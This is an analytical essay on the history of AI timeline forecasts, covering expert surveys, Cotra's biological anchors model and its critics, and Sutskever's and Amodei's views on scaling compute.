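Respondents gave hardware and algorithms equal weight, which was more credit for hardware than one might expect from a field reputed to think that only ideas mattered. Their answers are hard to convert into shares of the credit. If progress were the sum of a part due to hardware and a part due to algorithms, halving algorithmic progress would remove only half of the second part, so the 50% loss that respondents estimated would mean algorithms deserved all the credit. Their 50% estimate for a 5-fold rather than 20-fold fall in hardware costs would give hardware all the credit too, because a 5-fold fall is slightly more than half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. The answers make more sense if hardware and algorithms each achieve little without improvements in the other.

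A person with that view could reject the run-it-larger version of the scaling hypothesis and still agree that computing power had been essential. The questions also asked only about past progress. AI Impacts published no breakdown of the answers by when respondents expected HLMI, so the published results don't show whether people who gave hardware more credit expected it sooner.

In answer to an open-ended question, 74 people described a common misunderstanding about AI. Thirteen of them said that others underestimate the distance to AGI at the current rate of progress, and only two said that others overestimate it.

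*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argued that AGI within ten years was very unlikely. A reader who commented on the essay thought that intelligence scales with computation, and that faster chips, more funding and larger networks would drive most progress. He gave human-level performance on precisely specified tasks at least a 20% chance by 2030 and at least a 40% chance by 2040. One comment isn't a survey, but it shows that a person could believe in scaling without committing to an even chance of such performance within twenty years.

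### Four responses to the contradictions

Grace and colleagues first responded by publishing both dates. Their abstract gives 45 years for all tasks and 120 for all jobs, and they describe the questions as logically similar in the paper. Readers could therefore find the conflict themselves, which they couldn't have done from the more plausible number alone. But Grace and colleagues don't mention in the abstract that the order is impossible, and a casual reader could take the dates for two successive stages of progress.

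Some readers have treated HLMI and full automation as separate events. In a reply to the comment on *Thoughts on short timelines*, another reader noted that AI could already do many parts of a corporate executive's work, and argued that coordinating such abilities is plausibly the hardest part of AGI. People who take "task" to mean something small and well defined will reasonably expect tasks to be automated before jobs. But this explains the direction of the gap only if respondents misread the question, because the definition covered every task, and coordinating an executive's work is itself a task.

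Grace attributed the difference to framing, meaning that the way a question is asked changes the answer even when the logic stays the same. According to her post, people given the jobs version began by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated its date, before being asked about full automation. Anyone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all jobs. People asked directly about HLMI had no such reminder, and may have imagined a typical task instead of the last one.

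This explanation fits the evidence best, and someone could test it by asking people to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI. But it doesn't show which answer is more accurate. The detailed version might make people think harder and forecast better, or it might focus them on one unusual job. The difference between naming years and stating probabilities is also not fully consistent. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked ten of the survey's narrower forecasts and found that stating probabilities gave later dates in five, the same dates in three and earlier dates in two.

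The remaining response was to give the surveys little weight. Karnofsky did so before the 2016 results existed, describing survey answers as "essentially off-the-cuff". He thought most respondents had not built detailed models or broken the question into parts, and might not have allowed for the money and people then entering the field. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to answer between 10 and 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems rash without a clear path to the technology and a longer one seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. By his reading of past forecasts, the median predicted date had moved about a year later every year.

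In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 answers with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. He thought that people without a settled opinion make one up on the spot, so small changes in wording can sway them. Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* that Grace herself came to regard such guesses as only weak evidence.

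Not all respondents saw themselves as guessing. In the 2016 survey, 39% said they had thought about the arrival of HLMI a lot or a great deal, and 33% said a little or very little. They may not have worked out a forecast, but the figures make it unlikely that the question was new to most of them. Muehlhauser's rule of thumb also fits only the HLMI answers, and doesn't explain why respondents who were asked about jobs gave forecasts far beyond 50 years.

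If the survey answers are nearly worthless, they can't support long timelines or show that the field rejected scaling. Muehlhauser still drew one conclusion from them, which was that experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but didn't. His own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, which includes nearly every median in this section.

Karnofsky also made a criticism more relevant to scaling. If a few very general approaches turn out to be enough for transformative AI, a survey average would almost completely miss the views of the people working on them, because it gives those people no more weight than anyone else. A believer in scaling could accept every number in the 2016 survey and still object that most respondents worked on other approaches.

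*Thoughts on short timelines* adds that the surveys may not match what researchers said in private. It reports an impression that most people in the field confidently dismissed short timelines, even though surveys gave such timelines a noticeable probability. Averaging explains some of this, since a minority with high estimates can raise the average to 10%, a figure most of their colleagues would find absurd.

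### How the milestone forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at the video game Angry Birds. By early 2023, Levermore judged that 10 of them had happened, compared with about 9 implied by the experts' median answers.

To score the forecasts he used the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

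Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. When Levermore lengthened all their predicted waiting times by a factor of 1.5, the score worsened to about 0.27, and when he shortened them by the same factor, it worsened to 0.29. So the experts had judged the overall pace of progress well.

The experts were less accurate about which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies about 9 successes, would have scored 0.22. Levermore judged that text and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Developers had far more text and code to train on than data from robots, so a believer in scaling would have predicted roughly this pattern.

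Alexander graded the same forecasts and found six too early and six too late. He was especially impressed by the experts' forecast that AI would write a school essay in 2023, which he judged correct. But that success depends on how the question was asked. The 2023 date came from respondents asked to name years, while those asked for probabilities gave the essay only a 25% chance by 2026. The paper's combined forecast was 2026.

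The mathematics forecasts have done much worse. The median respondent who named a year expected AI to take 35 years, until about 2051, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2, using extra computing power on each problem, had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90.

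The good record on pace may also have been partly luck. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions. Alexander found that nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none arrived later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and achieved five milestones that the respondents had placed between four and ten years away. The respondents also expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the judges who graded the milestones considered this achieved in 2019.

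Alexander's explanation is that experts tend to say an event is about the same number of years away whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later, half the shift that repeating the same number of years would have produced. An expert who habitually says "in about six years" will seem to have foresight if the event happens six years later. This weakens any inference from the milestones to the predicted date for HLMI, which may come from the same habit with a larger number.

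### Medians after 2016

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060. The survey also returned to some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that three years of larger language models had led them to expect HLMI sooner.

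| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

All three surveys in the table used the 2016 definitions. The HLMI date barely changed over the six years that included GPT-3, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents according to AI Impacts, and drew on more conferences, so a different mix of respondents could explain some of the change. A survey published in September 2026 put HLMI at 2042. The answers about tasks and jobs were still contradictory in 2023, with a gap of 69 years between them.

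## How belief in scaling and a distant median can both be held

A person can believe in scaling and expect AGI to be decades away without contradiction. She may think the scaling hypothesis has only a modest chance of being true, or she may accept it and expect the necessary scale to take a long time to reach. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a detailed forecast based on the second view, with a median of about 2050. The surveys don't show whether researchers who gave more credit to scale also expected AGI sooner.

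### Partial belief

Let p be the probability that scaling known methods is enough for AGI. Let S(t) be the chance that AGI arrives within t years if scaling is enough, and N(t) the chance if it isn't and somebody has to find new methods. Then

P(AGI within t years) = p·S(t) + (1 − p)·N(t)

Take an invented forecaster who thinks that over the next 20 years S is 70% and N is 15%. If she gives the scaling hypothesis a 15% chance, her chance of AGI within 20 years is 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 23%. If she gives it 90%, the answer is about 65%. Her median falls inside the 20 years only when p is above

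(0.5 − 0.15) / (0.7 − 0.15) ≈ 0.64

Someone could give scaling a 60% chance of working and still have a median estimate for AGI more than 20 years away. Christiano's 2016 estimate of "more than 10%" for prosaic AGI is compatible with a median much later than that.

In this example, raising p by ten percentage points raises the chance of AGI within 20 years by 5.5 points. A forecaster who becomes more confident in scaling should therefore expect AGI sooner, unless she also decides that AGI needs more scale than she had thought.

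The result depends just as much on S. If S were 40% instead of 70%, even complete certainty about scaling would give only a 40% chance within 20 years, so the median would fall beyond that period whatever the value of p. S depends largely on how much more computing power is still needed and how fast developers can add it.

### The compute gap

If training compute grows at a steady rate, the time needed to close the gap is

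years = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ current compute) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude

Google's neural translation system, one of the largest documented training runs of 2016, is a good starting point for that year. OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" gives a rough estimate of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for it. Google's researchers had reported using 96 graphics cards for nine days, which comes to only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. OpenAI multiplied this by about 32 because the version Google put into service trained on much more data.

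Nobody knew how much compute AGI would need, so the table uses three invented requirements. In the first row, budgets stay flat and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. The last row uses the growth rate OpenAI reported in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Years to 10²⁶ FLOP | Years to 10³⁰ FLOP | Years to 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 35 | 68 | 109 |
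| 5-fold | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| 11.5-fold | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Two people in 2016 could both have been certain that scaling would work and that AGI needed 10³⁰ FLOP, yet one could have expected AGI in 2024 and the other in 2084. Better algorithms shorten the wait by lowering the compute requirement. If they halved the requirement every 2.5 years, the 68 years in the first row would fall to 34.

The fastest rate in the table comes from well-known results between 2012 and 2017, when OpenAI found that training compute grew 300,000-fold. (OpenAI's post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years. Faster chips contributed to the change, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

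Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had done so from Google's 2016 system, the largest run of 2020 would have used about 10²⁶ FLOP, but GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, used about 3 × 10²³. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, later concluded that OpenAI's estimate was too aggressive and that the trend may already have been breaking when the post came out. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses three times as much data as the organisation's earlier work, tentatively puts recent growth at four to five times a year, close to the middle row of the table.

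A forecaster in 2016 had none of these measurements. No forecast published that year seems to have estimated what developers would later pay to train a single model, so expectations about spending have to be inferred from other calculations. LeCun assumed a single graphics card when he arrived at 2045, Shakirov divided his imagined hardware among 2,000 researchers, and Karnofsky suspected that survey respondents hadn't allowed for the money entering the field. Most forecasts therefore resemble the first row more than the second, though few forecasters wrote down the assumption.

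There was also a technical reason to doubt that spending more would help. According to OpenAI, the large training runs of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 graphics cards, and adding more brought diminishing returns because of how researchers divided the work among the cards. In 2016 and 2017, researchers increasingly adopted methods that made much larger numbers of chips useful.

Budgets also limit rapid growth. If compute grew fivefold a year from 2016, the 10³⁰ FLOP run would happen around 2028. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the run would have cost $10 trillion at that year's prices. If prices halved every 2.5 years, it would cost about $1 trillion in 2028. OpenAI put the world's yearly spending on computer hardware at $1 trillion in 2018. A believer in scaling could accept very fast growth for several years and still expect it to slow long before 10³⁰ FLOP.

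### Data, engineering and the choice of target

AGI through scaling needs data and engineering as well as compute, so it can't arrive until all three are ready. Suppose, in another invented example, that the necessary chips will be affordable in 12 years, suitable training data will be available in 20, and building and testing the system will then take 3 more. The forecast is 23 years, and getting the chips sooner wouldn't change it.

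Data can take a long time to collect if the task is slow. It may take years, for example, to learn whether a business strategy worked. Running many trials at once produces more data but doesn't make a year-long trial shorter. A forecaster who thinks AGI must learn from long projects like this will expect a delay even with unlimited hardware, while one who thinks text already contains most of the necessary lessons won't expect that delay.

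Engineering can still cause delays after a training run becomes affordable, because somebody must build the data centre, get thousands of chips to work together and fix the mistakes in early attempts. Funders may also hesitate to pay for a method that has not yet worked at a smaller scale.

The two beliefs can also concern different levels of capability. Someone might expect scaling to produce a system that does most office work within 15 years, but give a median of 50 years for machines that can do every job, including physical ones. These forecasts would seem contradictory only if a reader took both to refer to AGI. The 77-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs in the 2016 survey shows how much the wording alone can matter.

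Some combinations of these beliefs are still inconsistent. N(t) can't be negative, so if p·S(t) is more than 50%, the median must fall within t years, however pessimistic the forecaster is about new methods. Someone who is 90% sure that scaling is enough, and 80% sure that in that case the compute, data and engineering will all be ready within 20 years, must give at least a 72% chance of AGI in that time, so she can't consistently hold a median 40 years away for the same kind of AGI.

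A person is also inconsistent if they explain a late forecast with a low p but rely on a high p to claim that they believed in scaling early. This is easier to do in a recollection than in a document from the time, and the 2016 documents discussed earlier don't contain a clear case of it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra worked out the compute gap in much more detail. She posted her report on LessWrong on 18 September 2020 and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) that it did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked when some project could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

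Cotra's calculation begins with the brain's computing speed, which a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with a central figure of about 10¹⁵. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report, explains that she multiplied the central figure by ten because human designs often do worse than evolved ones. This gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run a transformative model.

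Training costs far more than running, which Moravec had left out of his forecasts. For a neural network, Cotra's estimate has roughly this form:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × number of training samples × seconds per sample

A "second of experience" is the amount of data a person takes in during one second. The number of samples comes from measurements of how much data it takes to train networks of different sizes, and is around 10¹⁴ for a network as large as the brain. The last quantity, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be one second for predicting the next word and several years for running a company. Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty and made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

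She added three estimates that rest on other comparisons with biology. The six together are the "biological anchors".

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about as much as a brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient design | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Each sample takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 20% |
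| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a long horizon | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Each sample takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Each sample takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training costs as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's summary, which swaps the weights for short and long horizons, so the weights here come from Astral Codex Ten. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

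The evolution anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, about the speed of a tiny worm's nervous system. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds, which gives only 10²⁴ FLOP, a few times what GPT-3 used. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because the lower figure would have meant that programs that already existed had a substantial chance of being transformative.

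All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy.

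A simplified calculation for 2050 shows how these fit together. If the US economy was worth $21 trillion in 2020 and grew by 3% a year, 1% of it would be about $500 billion in 2050. Twelve price halvings would let a dollar buy 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the largest run would use about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms had improved a thousandfold by then, that run would be equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the median requirements of four anchors that together have 65% of the weight. But the distribution around each median is very wide, which lowers the total probability, and the full model gave a 47% chance by 2050.

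"Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

In terms of the earlier formula, the model puts 90% of its weight on training one very large model with something like known methods, and makes no allowance for other routes. Its 47% by 2050 therefore corresponds to p = 0.9, N = 0 and S of about 52% over 30 years. The late median comes almost entirely from the cost of the compute. Cotra chose a single enormous training run because developers could eventually do it by brute force, although she did not think it was the most likely route to transformative AI. They would presumably take any cheaper route they found first. This makes the date a soft upper limit, but she also expected unforeseen obstacles, and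 in the end treated it as a central estimate.

The result looked stable when Alexander tried different inputs on Astral Codex Ten. He changed the weights, cut the maximum spending to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of these changes pushed the date later and others earlier, so they partly cancelled out. The test is therefore little help in judging how far the median would move if several inputs were wrong in the same direction.

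### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied with an invented dialogue in which he argues with Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. He thought only the first follows a trend that can be extrapolated. In his view, the brain's computation is no better a guide to the third than its 20 watts are to how much electricity the first AGI will use.

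Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought a smooth rate of improvement misrepresented how knowledge grows. If better algorithms only halve the compute needed every few years, an old method should match a new one if given moderately more compute. By his reckoning, the model implied that a network using nothing invented after 2017 could match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with about twice its compute. It also implied that the methods of 2006 could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found both implications absurd, and concluded that if AGI came around 2040, it would come from a method that nobody in 2021 knew how to use.

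Yudkowsky took this as a reason to think the estimate was more likely to be too late than too early, though he offered few dates of his own. Researchers keep what they learn and look for the most efficient method available, so he expected new ideas to reduce the resources needed for AGI over time. The same point could have supported longer timelines, since deep learning might fail and the necessary idea might take a century to arrive.

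Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the model's answer. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, which fits Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt. It says that people always predict strong AI 30 years from the time of the forecast. Yudkowsky suggested that adjustable inputs had helped the model arrive at a date people would find reasonable.

Yudkowsky's readers focused on the argument about algorithms. Shulman replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, and that more compute also helps researchers find better algorithms. So he thought compute should have "pride of place" in a forecast, alongside labour and time. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether any reasonable amount of extra compute would let a simple scripted chatbot compete with GPT-3.

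Mark Xu answered that each algorithm improves with more compute up to a certain range, and very little above it. New algorithms extend the range. On this view, Yudkowsky was right that the methods of 2006 could not have matched AlphaGo, but a forecast can still work if researchers regularly find a new algorithm by the time the old one stops improving. Christiano's comparison of old and new chess programs fits this fairly well, since the old ones could not scale up to modern strength.

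Kosoy thought this was a problem for Cotra's main anchors. These are estimates of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with 2020 algorithms, and they may not correspond to anything if networks trained with those algorithms stop improving before they reach that size. Xu admitted that the starting estimate might go wrong in much the way an estimate in watts would. He defended the model's growth rates better than he defended the anchors.

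Platt's law was a weaker objection. According to Astral Codex Ten, Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts fitted it. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, ran a regression and agreed that the fit was poor. It looked better after he removed every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. Even a perfect fit would show only that people tend to choose similar dates, not that Cotra's reasoning was wrong.

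### Cotra's revision and the model's record by 2026

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. In 2020, she had put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at about 15%. She now put that chance at 35%, with 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She still saw possible regulation and the size of the necessary investment as reasons for later dates.

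In the new forecast, the cumulative probability of AGI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one a year in the following decade. A forecast that mixes belief and doubt about scaling can easily follow this pattern. If scaling is enough, AGI probably arrives fairly early. If the 2030s pass without it, scaling probably wasn't enough, and the wait for new ideas could be long.

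By 2026 there were several years of data to compare with the model's inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) relies on John Crox's comparison, which used Epoch AI's measurements and projections. Crox mainly checked Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs and assumed much too low a rate of algorithmic progress.

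| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

"Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

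Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition in which the necessary compute halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not test improvements on a system that didn't exist yet. The measured rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold, and that much of the apparent progress may come from better data.

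Cotra may also have underestimated later spending. She assumed that the budget for the largest training run would grow by about 40% a year after 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure the price of a single run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. That is well above the $1 billion Cotra expected for one run in 2025, but it covers a whole year of training and experiments.

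Other critics had noticed the weakness in advance. Astral Codex Ten credits the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist with pointing out how little research supported the algorithmic forecast, although his main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain trends. Using ranges instead would probably have raised the chance of arrival by 2030 above the 8% that Cotra reported.

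Yudkowsky was apparently right about the direction of the error, but his reasons have held up less well. He had suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, and Astral Codex Ten argues that no new paradigm of the kind he expected had appeared by early 2026. Still, his argument allowed for early AGI either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and the first looked increasingly plausible.

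*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, gives Yudkowsky more credit. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute more while answering. The reply treats this as the kind of change he had warned about, because it altered the relationship between training compute and ability. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter objected that the gain is limited, since long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Both could be right, because a one-time gain worth two years of progress would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2030 but very little to one for 2050.

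The reply also attacks averaging the anchors. Multiplying several rough guesses works well when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. It doesn't help if the comparison with biology is meaningless, and most of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in worms. Astral Codex Ten argues in defence that the extreme anchors balance each other, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, hardly changes the date. This shows that the extreme anchors had little effect on the date, but it doesn't establish that the remaining one is correct, which nobody can check until a transformative model exists.

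Some later forecasters still estimate how much more compute is needed, but no longer base the estimate on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that predicts when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates the effective compute this requires by using data on how long a programming task AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, an AI testing organisation. The forecasters still have to guess how long a task such a system would need to handle, and they have guessed between a few weeks and a few months.

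## 2017 to 2020, from missing ideas to missing computing power

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that clusters mattered less than top people. By July 2017, he saw computing power as the main obstacle. He still thought ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers also began to measure how much scale improved neural networks. Cotra's 2020 forecast depended mainly on when developers could afford enough computing power, though she expected a much longer wait than Sutskever had.

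### Sutskever's emails of June and July 2017

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote that a cluster can run one big experiment quickly or many experiments at the same time. He credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Until recently, extra machines had only let researchers run more experiments, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of graphics cards to run an experiment 100 times bigger than on one machine, in about the same time. He estimated that a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before, and asked for ten times as many graphics cards within two months. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was not a constraint. OpenAI released both emails in its December 2024 post about Musk.

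OpenAI was then training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Experiments on a simpler one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores each, and Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger. The program learned by competing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Sutskever called self-play a key path to AGI because an opponent of equal ability provides the right level of challenge however good the program becomes.

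In his email of 12 July, with the subject "The business of building AGI", Sutskever wrote that neural networks, the earliest and simplest ideas about AI, had been "right all along" and had needed modern hardware. He claimed that breakthroughs consistently came from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of the details in longer experiments and use a bigger model if an experiment takes less time. The largest model a team can train in about ten days therefore limits what it can discover. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

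He also wrote that "several key ideas" were still missing. Researchers did not know how to make a system use what it had learned about one subject to learn another, be curious, discover underlying causes as a scientist does, or adapt to unfamiliar situations. But he thought history showed that people would find the right algorithms if they could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days. One of his examples was a Google project that used a hundred times the usual compute to search for a good network design, work that normally takes up researchers' time.

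This is still deep learning plus breakthroughs, the weakest version of the scaling claim. But Sutskever's view of where breakthroughs come from changed between the two years. This had a large effect on his timeline, because it is possible to estimate when a given amount of hardware will be affordable, but not when a missing idea will turn up.

Sutskever wrote that in "as little as four years", a single overnight experiment might use enough compute to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation. Counting from July 2017, the hardware would be ready in 2021 and AGI would arrive between 2023 and 2025. These dates assume the shortest wait he had in mind for the hardware, and he gave no probability, so they aren't a median estimate. If the hardware took eight years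 instead, the range would be 2027 to 2029.

He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI had 600 graphics cards at the time, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million.

The date depended on deep learning hardware getting ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it 10,000 times faster after four. Recent progress made this less strange than it sounds. Nvidia's leading AI chip had gone from about 21 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 125 trillion in 2017, because the company added circuits designed for neural networks. But its 2020 successor reached 312 trillion, only 2.5 times as many after three years.

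Sutskever was asking a funder for money, so he had a reason to emphasise hardware in 2017, just as he may have had a reason to emphasise difficulties in 2016. His private views may have changed less than the two sets of emails suggest.

### How his predictions turned out

Sutskever made four predictions for the following three years, to July 2020.

| Prediction | Result by July 2020 | What happened later |
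|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | Wrong. In October 2019 OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, but it succeeded in only 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions. | Robotics was still not solved in 2026. |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | Wrong for neural networks. (An older kind of theorem-proving program had done this in 1996.) | In January 2026 AI systems solved a 1975 problem by Paul Erdős and others, largely on their own. |
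| AI consistently wins programming competitions | Wrong | DeepMind's AlphaCode reached about the middle of the human rankings in 2022. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world university finals, one more than the best human team. |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | Roughly right. In January 2020 Google's Meena gave sensible, specific replies 79% of the time, compared with 86% for people. | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of short conversations. |

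His shorter-term predictions were just as uneven. In June 2017 he expected OpenAI to solve one-against-one Dota within a month, and it beat the world's best players on 11 August. Its program for the full game beat the world champions in April 2019. He also promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube or do one of two similar tricks. Solving the cube took 28 months and required a different learning algorithm. In July he wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network, by the end of August. They are still a problem in 2026.

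Sutskever was most accurate about Dota, where a program can practise almost without limit, and least accurate about robots, which can't. The theorem and the programming contest each took a little over eight years instead of three. If AGI were late by the same factor, it would take roughly 16 to 22 years instead of the six to eight he predicted, and would arrive between 2033 and 2039. Two late predictions are weak evidence, but they suggest that his dates were much too early even where the progress he expected did come.

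He was also partly wrong about how the progress would happen. He did not propose in either email training a very large network to predict text, which became the starting point for chatbots and for later systems that did well in mathematics and programming. By coincidence, Google researchers posted the paper introducing the transformer on 12 June 2017, the day of his first email.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

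Dario Amodei, one of the three advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, had joined OpenAI by then. There he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described in February 2026 to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled listing seven things that matter:

1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data, which must cover a broad range of material.
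4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning a reward.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which makes training numerically stable.

(Amodei described the last two together, as "things around normalization or conditioning", so the division between them is approximate.)

Amodei said he was writing about AI in general. He thought the same few factors would decide progress in robotics, reasoning and game-playing, which at the time each had their own researchers and methods. He denied that cleverness and special techniques matter very much, or that each new ability needs a new method.

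This is close to the same-algorithms version of the claim, though the list leaves more room for ideas than its name suggests. For example, ResNet's shortcuts could count as conditioning because they made very deep networks trainable, but somebody still had to invent them. A critic could reasonably complain that any successful new technique can be classified under one of the last three items afterwards. But the hypothesis excludes some things, such as the built-in models of objects and people that Lake and his colleagues wanted, or the hand-built symbolic rules that Marcus thought necessary.

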